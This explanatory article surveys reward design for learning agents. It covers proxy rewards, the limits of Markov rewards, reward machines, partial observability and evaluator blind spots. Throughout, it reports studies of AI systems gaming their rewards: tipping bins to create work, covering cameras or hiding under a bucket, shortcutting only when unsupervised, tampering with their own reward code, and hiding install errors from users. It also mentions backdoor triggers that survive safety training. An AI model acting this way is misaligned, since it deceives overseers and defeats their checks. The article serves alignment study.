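# Turning designers' informal intent into objective functions for learning agents

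## What does it mean to turn an intention into an objective function?

An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to a result, so that a computer can compare results and search for better ones. Engineers choose an objective function instead of writing out a learning system's behaviour line by line, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system until its results score well. The choice is easy in chess, where a win counts as +1, a loss as −1, and nobody disputes who won. Most of the work that people want done has no such obvious score. A manager who asks for a tidy office can recognise an untidy one, but has probably never had to define tidiness in numbers, or decide how much a broken vase would count against it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the difficulty of using learning agents on real tasks to users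 having only an implicit understanding of the objective. Somebody still has to supply a formula, and training raises the score on that formula whether or not it matches what the manager had in mind.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a motor movement. Its policy is the rule that picks the next action, given what it has observed and done so far. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the return is the total of those numbers over a run. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

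Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated their survey of accident risks with a fictional robot whose job is to clean up messes in an office. The standard model of a task like this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a horizon, which is the number of steps in a run. For the robot, a state records where the robot stands, where each mess lies and what furniture is in the way. Its actions include moving, wiping and emptying a bin. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state once the current state and action are known; wiping a coffee stain might remove it nine times in ten. The word "Markov" marks the assumption that nothing earlier than the current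 state and action affects what comes next. If r₁ is the reward at the first step and rₙ the reward at the last, the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ],

where E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

Suppose the robot earns one point for each mess it cleans, a shift lasts 100 steps, each mess takes five steps to clean, and the office starts with six messes. A policy that cleans all six and then stops has a return of 6. Another policy cleans the same six messes in the first 30 steps, then repeatedly spends one step tipping over a bin and five steps cleaning up. It can do this eleven times in the remaining 70 steps, for a total return of 17. Training on this reward favours the bin-tipping policy. Amodei and colleagues mention this possibility, a robot that creates work to earn more reward, as an example of reward hacking, which means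 scoring well on the reward in ways that fail the designers' intent.

The learning algorithm in the example worked correctly, since it found the better policy by the only standard it had. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that using an MDP assumes a designer can assign rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. The mathematics defines the best behaviour for a given reward but does not specify where the reward should come from.

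### The reward design problem

Amodei and colleagues describe formal rewards as "an attempt to capture the designer's informal intent". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express that attempt mathematically as the reward design problem, which has four elements and which they take from 2010 work by Singh and colleagues.

| Element | What it is | For the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, r∗ | A function that scores behaviour exactly as the designers would want | How happy the office's users would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail |
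| World model, M̃ | An MDP without its reward | The office as the designers picture it: floor plan, furniture, kinds of mess, the effect of each tool |
| Set of proxy rewards, R̃ | The reward functions from which the designers can choose | Messes in the camera's view, messes cleaned, supplies used, and weighted sums of these |
| Agent model, π | A prediction of what the agent will do, given a proxy reward and the world model | What the designers expect the robot to do after training on, say, one point per mess |

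The designers must pick a proxy reward r̃ from the set R̃ so that the behaviour it produces does well by the true reward. Ideally they would find

r̃ = the r in R̃ that makes E[r∗(ξ)] largest, with ξ drawn from π(r, M̃),

where ξ is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in a run. The proxy appears in this expression only through the behaviour it brings about. A proxy therefore does not have to resemble the true reward; it has to lead a particular agent, in a particular world, to do what the true reward would score highly.

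Any of the elements can be at fault. The designers of the bin-tipping robot may have had a good world model, one in which bins can tip over, and still have failed to predict what policy training would produce. The damage shows up only when the policy is scored differently. Even a crude stand-in for the true reward, which subtracts one point for every step that a mess lies on the floor, puts the bin-tipping policy 55 points below the policy that stops after six messes. Training on that stand-in would not reliably fix the problem, because the robot would have to count messes with its own sensors and would detect none if its camera were covered.

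A proxy may differ from the true reward deliberately or by mistake. Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, which may learn better from a reward chosen to differ from the designer's real criterion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues focused instead on the designer's mistakes, and proposed inverse reward design, in which an agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant.

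Recent work on generating rewards automatically keeps this structure but replaces r∗. *STRIDE* (2025), which concerns walking and running in humanoid robots, uses a fitness function F instead. The designer cannot derive a good reward directly from F but can use it to score a trained policy, and the task is to find reward code whose trained policy scores highest. A computer can search for this code because every component, including F, is code. Using a coded F is reasonable for locomotion, since distance and falls are easy to count. For an office robot, a coded F would be another proxy, and the designer would face the original difficulty again when choosing F.

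### Six sources of reward hacking

A designer can get an objective wrong by leaving things out. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock over the vase. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect. By rewarding only one aspect of a large environment, the designer implicitly expresses indifference to everything else in it. The designer should have formalised something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense". Adding a penalty for broken vases would not cover shorted sockets or damaged walls.

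Reward hacking differs in that the agent satisfies the stated objective without doing the job. The survey lists six ways in which it can come about:

- Partially observed goals arise because the task concerns the state of the world while the robot has only imperfect sensors, so designers end up rewarding what the sensors report.
- Complicated systems offer more room for faults, and the chance that some exploitable flaw affects the reward grows with the complexity of the agent and of the strategies open to it.
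- Abstract rewards refer to concepts that may need a neural network to recognise them, and such a network can give extremely high scores to inputs that do not deserve them.
- Goodhart's law applies when a measure tracks the task in ordinary use but comes apart from it under strong optimisation, as with a robot that earns reward for using bleach and pours it down the drain.
- Feedback loops let one component of the objective amplify itself, as when an advertising system prints popular advertisements in larger type, which brings them more clicks and so more popularity.
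- Environmental embedding means that some physical device has to compute the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with that device or put pressure on a person who supplies the score.

The discussion below is organised around three of these: partially observed goals, abstract rewards and Goodhart's law. They concern what an objective measures and would remain even if the software had no flaws. Complicated systems and environmental embedding have more to do with the machinery that computes the reward. Amodei and colleagues regard feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law.

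Amodei and colleagues proposed that wrong objectives come from general causes, such as goals that the agent cannot fully observe, which make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. They rejected the view that each case is a separate mistake by its designer, because reward hacking had turned up in too many unrelated fields. In one of their examples, a genetic algorithm evolved a circuit that was meant to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby computer. If the causes are general, a remedy for one of them could carry over from one task to another. Painting and cleaning robots, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture.

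The argument rests on a pattern in examples, and its proponents conceded that in simple systems designers can often correct the fault after testing with little trouble. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more formal reason to think that such faults do not come only from a lack of skill. It models the designer as sending a message of k bits about the true reward, in the form of code, rules or labelled comparisons, from which the agent constructs the proxy. The mutual information I(r∗; r̃), the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward, can then be no larger than k. A good designer can waste fewer of the bits but cannot exceed this limit, and human preferences are too complex to fit into a message of practical length. The paper accepts that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that changing the objective typically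 resolves them. (It was written before July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill, a less clearly benign case.) Its proof of catastrophe applies to an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes. The bound on information still holds for a weaker agent, such as an office robot, but it does not determine how much harm the missing bits would do.

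A different objection is that all of this puts too much emphasis on the objective. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the survey's five problems with real cases. One of them fits the general-causes argument well. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in an oncology adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the designers used the material they could get, which was official guidelines and journal articles. The programme closed without any physician being confident enough to use the system on actual patients. The other cases involve different problems. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, US investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause, because managers could check on the behaviour of the cars'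 operators but rarely did. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, the company's aim of better accuracy was itself in tension with its subscribers' privacy.

No improvement to a reward function would have changed the managers' habits at Uber, and a reward that captured Netflix's intention perfectly would have captured the conflict too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds a principle from safety engineering, that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. A safe system therefore needs more than a faithful objective. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whose intention the objective should be faithful to, so that they could study a single agent with a single user.

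### Where the intention gets lost

Even with one designer and one settled intention, the intention can be lost at three points. The first is between the wish and the written objective. The office's users want a clean office, but the designer writes "one point per mess cleaned", which rewards the number of messes cleaned rather than the cleanliness of the office.

The second lies between the written objective and the code and sensors that compute it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the rewards that would encourage the intended task from the rewards the agent actually receives, which a program computes from sensor data. Even if the designers wrote a sound rule, a bug in the program or a smear on the lens can change the rewards the agent receives. The agent might also change them itself by interfering with the program or with the information that reaches it, both of which Everitt and colleagues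 call reward tampering. They cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

The third place lies between the reward and what the trained agent has learned. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and receives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same numbers, so the training data fit both goals equally well. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the door or, just as competently, to the red objects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known toy case in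 which an agent received reward if and only if it collected a coin, but learned to go to the end of the level instead. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, document further examples in deep learning systems where, as in these two cases, the designers' specification was correct.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the usual names for this division. Outer alignment, the subject here, is the problem of matching the training objective to the programmers' intended goal, and it covers both the written objective and the machinery that computes it. Inner alignment is the problem of matching the trained system's goal to that training objective. They defined inner alignment only for trained systems that themselves search among options using an internal objective, but many writers now apply the term to any mismatch between the reward and the learned goal.

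The border is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and colleagues place reward tampering wholly within outer alignment, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that it can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization, since the agent has learned to pursue the reward signal rather than the task. The first classification is more useful to a designer, who can inspect and repair a sensor or program without knowing what the agent has learned. But a weak objective can also shape the learned goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which AI systems were trained in environments that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Some of the systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and modify their reward function.

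## Can every intention be written as a reward function?

The reward design problem assumes that the designers have at least one good reward to choose. Suppose the cleaning robot's designers know exactly what they want, write code without bugs, and have a training method that always finds the best policy for a given reward. They would still fail if no reward function expressed what they want. The reward hypothesis is the claim that such a function always exists. It usually states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2004 statement by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and the slides presenting that work also name Michael Littman. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field should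 relax three assumptions, including this one.

In the reward design problem, the true reward r∗ scores a whole trajectory at once. An ordinary reward function is Markov, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. An intention can be written in this form only if some choice of these rewards, summed over a trajectory, ranks behaviour as the designers would.

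### What a designer's preferences must look like

Bowling and colleagues start from a designer's preferences and ask when a Markov reward can reproduce them. A history is a sequence of observations and actions. A policy in an uncertain world can lead to many histories, so the designer compares lotteries, which assign a probability to each history. A Markov reward can reproduce the designer's preferences only if they meet five conditions, the first four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

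- Completeness requires the designer to prefer one of any two lotteries or to be indifferent between them. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies it, but someone who holds that justice and mercy cannot be compared at all does not.
- Transitivity rules out circles, such as preferring a tidy office to a quiet one, a quiet one to a cheap one, and a cheap one to a tidy one.
- Independence means that a designer who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate. It rules out some goals that set a limit on an average.
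- Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. It rules out absolute priorities, as when a designer would refuse any chance of an injury, however small, in exchange for a tidier office.
- Temporal γ-indifference concerns what happens when the same step comes before each of two histories. The strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the added step, but the preference may not reverse.

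The independence condition can fail when a goal contains a limit. Suppose the designers want as many clean-ups as possible, provided the robot breaks no more than one item per shift on average. Policy A cleans 10 messes and breaks one item per shift, while policy B cleans 16 and breaks two. The designers prefer A, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot works at all on a given shift. A then averages 5 messes and half a breakage, and B averages 8 messes and one breakage. Both are within the limit and B cleans more, so the designers now prefer B, even though the same coin flip applies to both policies. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity.

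Their main theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount γ reproduce them through the rule

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t is a single step, h is the history that comes after it, and u is the value of a history. If γ is always 1, u is the plain sum of rewards used so far. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for goals that meet the conditions and fails for the rest.

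If a goal meets only the first four conditions, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history. The designer can define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far. Computing this reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a real agent or observer might not have.

Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have shown that people often violate the standard conditions of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. This reply is weaker when a designer's inconsistent judgements are the only statement of the goal.

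### A proof with two rooms

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues started from the behaviour a designer wants from a learning agent. The designer may state a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories. An ordering of trajectories can express a task such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty". They proved that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

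A small example shows why. The cleaning robot always visits the kitchen and then the meeting room, and in each room it puts the recycling bin to the left or the right of the door. The office's users want the bin on the same side in both rooms so that they can find it, but they do not care which side. The left-left and right-right policies are therefore acceptable, and the two mixed policies are not.

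Let k(L) and k(R) be the rewards for left and right in the kitchen, and m(L) and m(R) the rewards in the meeting room. The four policies have these returns:

- V(LL) = k(L) + m(L)
- V(RR) = k(R) + m(R)
- V(LR) = k(L) + m(R)
- V(RL) = k(R) + m(L)

Adding the first two gives k(L) + k(R) + m(L) + m(R), and so does adding the last two. Hence

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are equal whatever numbers the designer picks, so no Markov reward expresses the task. Discounting does not help, since it only multiplies the meeting-room rewards by a constant. Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this task, in which the agent must take each action in exactly one of two states. Both versions violate temporal γ-indifference, because the robot's action in the kitchen reverses the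 ranking of its possible actions in the meeting room.

The designer could pick a side and give one point for each bin on the left. Left-left then scores 2, each mixed policy scores 1, and right-right scores 0. If training finds the best policy, the users are happy. If it stops short, the reward favours the mixed policies, which they dislike, over right-right, which they like as much as left-left. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that any deterministic policy that chooses its action from the current state alone has some Markov reward that makes it optimal. They define a task as an ordering of all policies, however, because training in a complex environment often cannot find the best one.

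Abel and colleagues also tested how often the problem arises. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting some tasks had none, and the share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks in tiny environments are weak evidence of how often real designers would meet the problem, but they show that it is not confined to contrived cases. The check uses an efficient algorithm that, for a finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. Designers can use it too, but they have to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

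### Trade-offs, risks and lost options

Many intentions involve several aims. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule for trading off several rewards only if the rule amounts to adding them up with fixed weights. Suppose the office has two floors, and the designers want to maximise the number of messes cleaned on the worse-served floor. A robot that stays upstairs cleans 10 messes there and none below, one that stays downstairs does the opposite, and one that divides its time cleans 4 on each floor because it loses time on the stairs. With positive weights w₁ and w₂ for the two floors, dividing its time scores 4(w₁ + w₂), but the better of the other two policies scores at least 5(w₁ + w₂), so no positive weights rank the policy the designers prefer first. A single Markov reward also cannot express strict priorities, or goals in which one reward must reach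 a threshold before another counts.

Risk aversion poses a related problem. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this caution by applying a function that grows more and more slowly, such as the square root, to the total. The reliable policy then scores √5, or about 2.2, and the gamble averages about 1.7. But the first clean-up now has to add 1 to the score and the second only 0.41, so the reward for a clean-up depends on how many came before it. Skalse and Abate showed that a Markov reward cannot achieve this. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the returns of one are a rescaled and shifted version of the other's, and taking a square root does more than rescale and shift. The proof assumes a discount factor of at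 least 0.5, which nearly all practical systems use. It also covers trajectories that may be impossible in a given environment, and in some special environments a designer who knew the layout in detail could get round it.

Skalse and Abate add a class of goals that few had studied before, which they call modal. Their example is that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. A robot can obey this without ever going back, so the reward has to depend on what the robot could have done as well as on what it did. In one known environment, the designer can list every state the robot cannot return from and penalize each one. No single reward does this for all environments, and making the list requires the detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Modal goals matter for side effects because a rule against changes the robot cannot undo could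 cover a broken vase, a shorted socket and a damaged wall without a separate penalty for each.

Such goals may still be learnable. Specialised algorithms exist for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal goals, but their users give up the convenience of a single reward that any standard training method can maximise.

### Giving the agent a memory

The designer can solve the two-room problem by making the state in the meeting room also record where the bin went in the kitchen, then giving one point for a match and nothing otherwise. Both acceptable policies then score 1, and both mixed ones score 0. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others resolved their own counterexample in 2022 by constructing a new state in this way. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore argue that the fault lay in the description of the state.

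Adding information about the past to the state works well for goals about order, consistency or earlier events. It also works for the cautious designer. If the state records the number of messes cleaned so far, n, the robot can earn √(n + 1) − √n for the next one, and these rewards add up to the square root of the total. It does not work for the limit on average breakages, because a record of one shift contains nothing about the other shifts in the average. A record of what happened also doesn't show what else the robot could have done. A richer state can fix violations of temporal γ-indifference, but not of independence or continuity.

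Recording history in the state also increases the number of states. Suppose the robot visits ten rooms in a fixed order and places a bin on the left or right in each. A state that records every earlier placement has 1,023 possible values over the round, and each further room roughly doubles the number. Abel and colleagues gave this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on the full history are a realistic target for learning. But for this task, the state only needs to record the current room and whether the robot has placed no bins, only left ones, only right ones or some of each, which gives at most 40 combinations. To reduce the state this way, the designer has to know which facts about the past matter.

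A reward machine can express such a compact memory. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of machine states, a set of yes-or-no propositions about the world, a rule for moving from one machine state to another when certain propositions hold, and a reward for each move. A labelling function determines which propositions hold at each step. The agent chooses its actions based on the world state and the machine state together, and the reward is Markov over these pairs.

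One of their test commands tells an agent on a grid of coloured triangles and circles to go to a red object, then a blue one, then a green one, while always avoiding triangles. A reward machine for it needs five states:

| Machine state | What the agent reaches | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Red circle | Red visited | 0 |
| Red visited | Blue circle | Red and blue visited | 0 |
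| Red and blue visited | Green circle | Finished | 1 |
| Any of the above | Triangle | Failed | 0 |

Designers can also write the command as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about how events follow one another:

F (red ∧ F (blue ∧ F green)) ∧ G ¬triangle.

Here F means "eventually", G means "always", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A run either satisfies the formula or does not, so the agent's objective is to maximize the probability of satisfying it.

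Reward machines can express whatever temporal logic can about runs that end, according to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025). In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and proved that, for endless runs, reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other cannot. They argue that none of the 17 is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines also cannot count without limit, as Parac and colleagues point out, so a machine for the cautious cleaning robot would need a separate state for every possible total.

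Experts used to build these machines by hand. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model produce the machine and the labelling code from a description and a picture of the environment. A second model criticised the drafts, and a person could correct them. In one task, the agent had to find the key to a door, behind which was the key to another door. An agent trained with the generated machine solved the task almost perfectly, while agents without one made no progress. In a test on 1,000 tasks, larger models produced correct machines more often, although a language model judged whether they were correct.

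Parac and colleagues compared machines generated by a language model with ones written by experts. The model attempted each of twelve commands ten times and produced an equivalent machine in 114 of the 120 attempts. The other six machines were malformed. But the commands already specified the order of events and what to avoid. A manager who asks for a tidy office specifies neither, so a model would have to guess both. Parac and colleagues also trained their agents with the expert-written machines, so the experiment did not test the whole process from command to behaviour.

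The labelling function was a bigger source of problems than the reward machines. In these experiments, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, had to decide from pictures which propositions were true. A simulated robot arm was told to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. With the same reward machine, its success rate was 53 per cent using the model's labels and 97 per cent using correct ones, because the model often could not tell whether the drawer and the window were closed.

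## What if the agent cannot see whether the goal is met?

The simulated robot arm in the drawer-and-window task failed because a model misread pictures by accident. Training can also teach an agent to cause such misreadings. A program that computes rewards from a camera in an office can only reward pictures in which the office looks clean, whether or not it is. The agent can usually get such a picture by cleaning, but if there is an easier way, it will tend to learn that instead.

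Amodei and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming that the agent experiences its reward directly, even if it has a poor view of its surroundings.

### Covering the camera

Suppose an office has four messes and a shift lasts five steps. At each step the robot can clean one mess or cover its camera. The table compares a robot that cleans with one that covers its camera and then does nothing, under two rewards.

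| Reward after each step | Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the messes the camera shows | Clean | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Minus the messes the camera shows | Cover the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the messes expected, given the whole history | Clean | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Minus the messes expected, given the whole history | Cover the camera | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −20 |

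With the camera's count as the reward, the best policy leaves all four messes on the floor. The second reward uses the expected number of messes, given everything the robot has observed and done. If the robot has just covered the lens, a black picture is no evidence that the messes are gone, so the expected number stays at four. A robot that covers the camera and then cleans blind earns −10, which is worse than the −6 for cleaning from the start, because it wastes the first step.

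The second reward works for a general reason. Let m be the number of messes after a given step and h the history up to that point. The reward is then

ρ(h) = −E[m | h].

Averaging ρ(h) over the histories a policy could produce gives −E[m], the average reward the designers would have given if they could see every mess. This holds at every step and for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Amodei and colleagues rely on this kind of equivalence when they state that there is always a reward defined on actions and observations that matches the true objective.

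To compute the expectation, the designer replaces the hidden state of the office with a belief state, which is a probability for each state the office might be in. Beliefs then serve as the states of a new MDP. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief b′ in a state s′ is proportional to

P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the possible previous states s. The sum predicts what the action did, and the first factor corrects the prediction using the observation. Suppose wiping removes a stain nine times in ten, and the robot wipes one with its camera covered. The prediction lowers the expected number of messes from 4 to 3.1. The black picture changes nothing, since it is equally likely whether or not the stain came off.

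Amodei and colleagues add that such a reward is often too complicated to use. If 20 places in an office can each be clean or dirty, the office has more than a million possible states, and the belief must include a probability for each. The reward at one step may also depend on something the robot did an hour earlier. Designers must model the sensors too, including the ways they can fail. If the model leaves out the possibility that the camera is covered, an empty picture can only mean a clean office, and covering the camera earns 0 again.

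### Delusion boxes and buckets

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) generalizes the covered camera to a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of ideal agent would use one. A reinforcement learner would, because its reward is part of its observations and it can set that part to the maximum of 1. It does not have to be sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will use the box by the time the probability it assigns to the box being real exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds when r̄ is 0.5.

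An agent with a goal defined by its observations would fake those observations, and an agent rewarded for predicting its inputs would make them predictable. Of the four kinds of agent, only the one that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, since it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argued for most of these claims without fully proving them, and no computer could run their agents. They showed which agents have an incentive to use the box, but not whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find it.

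Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two ordinary algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in small grid environments. Each environment had a reward that the agent received and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scored what the designers wanted. In one environment, the agent had to water tomato plants, each of which had a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward was the number of tomatoes that looked watered. One cell held a bucket, and an agent standing there with the bucket over its head saw every plant as watered. Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward under the bucket while the plants dried out.

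In another environment, the agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor was present, and nothing otherwise. A supervisor was present in half of the runs, and the agent could tell when. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* compares this to diesel cars that ran differently during emissions tests. Language models can also learn to behave differently depending on a cue. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The behaviour could survive later safety training.

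One objection is that these tests are unfair, because the agent has no way to know that the bucket is a cheat. A sprinkler that waters every tomato at once would look the same to the agent and would be a clever solution. Leike and colleagues accept that a pure reward maximiser cannot tell the difference, and regard this as the reason to study the problem. An agent that navigates badly has an incentive to improve, because better navigation earns more reward, but it has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward.

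### A robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested both the failure and a possible fix. A robot has 40 steps in a grid of 25 cells, four of which hold dirt and one a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. The robot can therefore raise the proxy reward without finishing the job, either by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it.

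Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, delivered none, and scored the sensor's maximum of 24 every time. The other delivered dirt as intended and averaged 23.9 on the sensor with 3.6 deliveries, so the sensor scores barely distinguished the two. Osei then trained a neural network on the proxy reward using one fixed layout. Its final policy scored 23 on the sensor, covered two cells and delivered nothing.

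The cure was a penalty of 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The robot trained this way also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Osei proves that in this environment

proxy total = true total + cost total,

where the proxy total is the increase in the sensor's count and the cost total is the number of times the robot covered dirt or ended a run still carrying it. A designer who prevented more than K such events per run would therefore know that deliveries fell short of the increase in the sensor's count by at most K. The experiment did not impose such a limit.

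The identity also shows that the method assumes the designer can count the covered and undelivered units. That designer could subtract these counts from the sensor's total to get the number of deliveries, which is the true reward. The penalty works because it supplies the information that the sensor lacked. The robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations, and performance slipped back towards that of the unpenalised robot.

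Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The sensor starts at 20 and ends at 23, an increase of three, but the accounting for the unpenalised robot lists only two. The penalised robot covered nothing but had a cost of 1, so it ended the run holding a unit of dirt, although the text describes its policy as free of abandonment.

### Evaluators with a partial view

People who judge an agent's work, like cameras, may be unable to see whether it has met the goal. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

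Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when an agent learns its reward from people's comparisons of behaviour and those people see only part of it. Let G be the true return of a trajectory, and G_obs the return that an evaluator would expect after seeing only the observations. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives its true value J, its apparent value J_obs and its two average errors. The two failures are then defined relative to a reference policy:

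- Deceptive inflation means that a policy has a higher apparent value than the reference policy and a higher average overestimation error.
- Overjustification means that a policy has a lower true value than the reference policy and a lower average underestimation error.

The cleaning robot can show both. Its true return is minus the number of messes left at the end of a shift. In one office, the users never look under the rug, and the robot has time to clean only three of four messes. In another, the mess is inside four closed cupboards, and users who can't see inside assume that two are still dirty.

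| Policy | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean three messes and leave one in view | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep all four under the rug | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Clean all four cupboards and close them | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean three cupboards and prop all four open | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Sweeping is deceptive inflation relative to the first policy. Propping the doors open is overjustification relative to the third policy, because the robot cleans less in order to make its work visible. Neither definition mentions intent, so a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without anything like a plan to deceive.

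Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong when each state always produces the same observation. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that is best, assuming that neither is also best by the other standard. Its J_obs − J is therefore larger, which requires either more overestimation, making it a case of deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, making it a case of overjustification.

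In their examples, an assistant installs software while a user reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the user tends to assume that no message about a package means the assistant never tried to install it, hiding a failed attempt looks better than showing it, so training favours hiding. Conversely, when successful installations are silent by default, a suspicious user who takes silence to mean that nothing happened will push the assistant towards long logs that the user does not want to read.

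Designers could correct for this if they knew what evaluators believe when they see a given log, by crediting the feedback to what the evaluator thought had happened. In a test with a simulated evaluator, standard training picked the wrong policy in all four cases, and training with the correct belief model picked the right one in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, since the feedback in that case also fitted other returns. In their first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so designers cannot learn separate values for the two cases from any amount of feedback. Some returns that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would.

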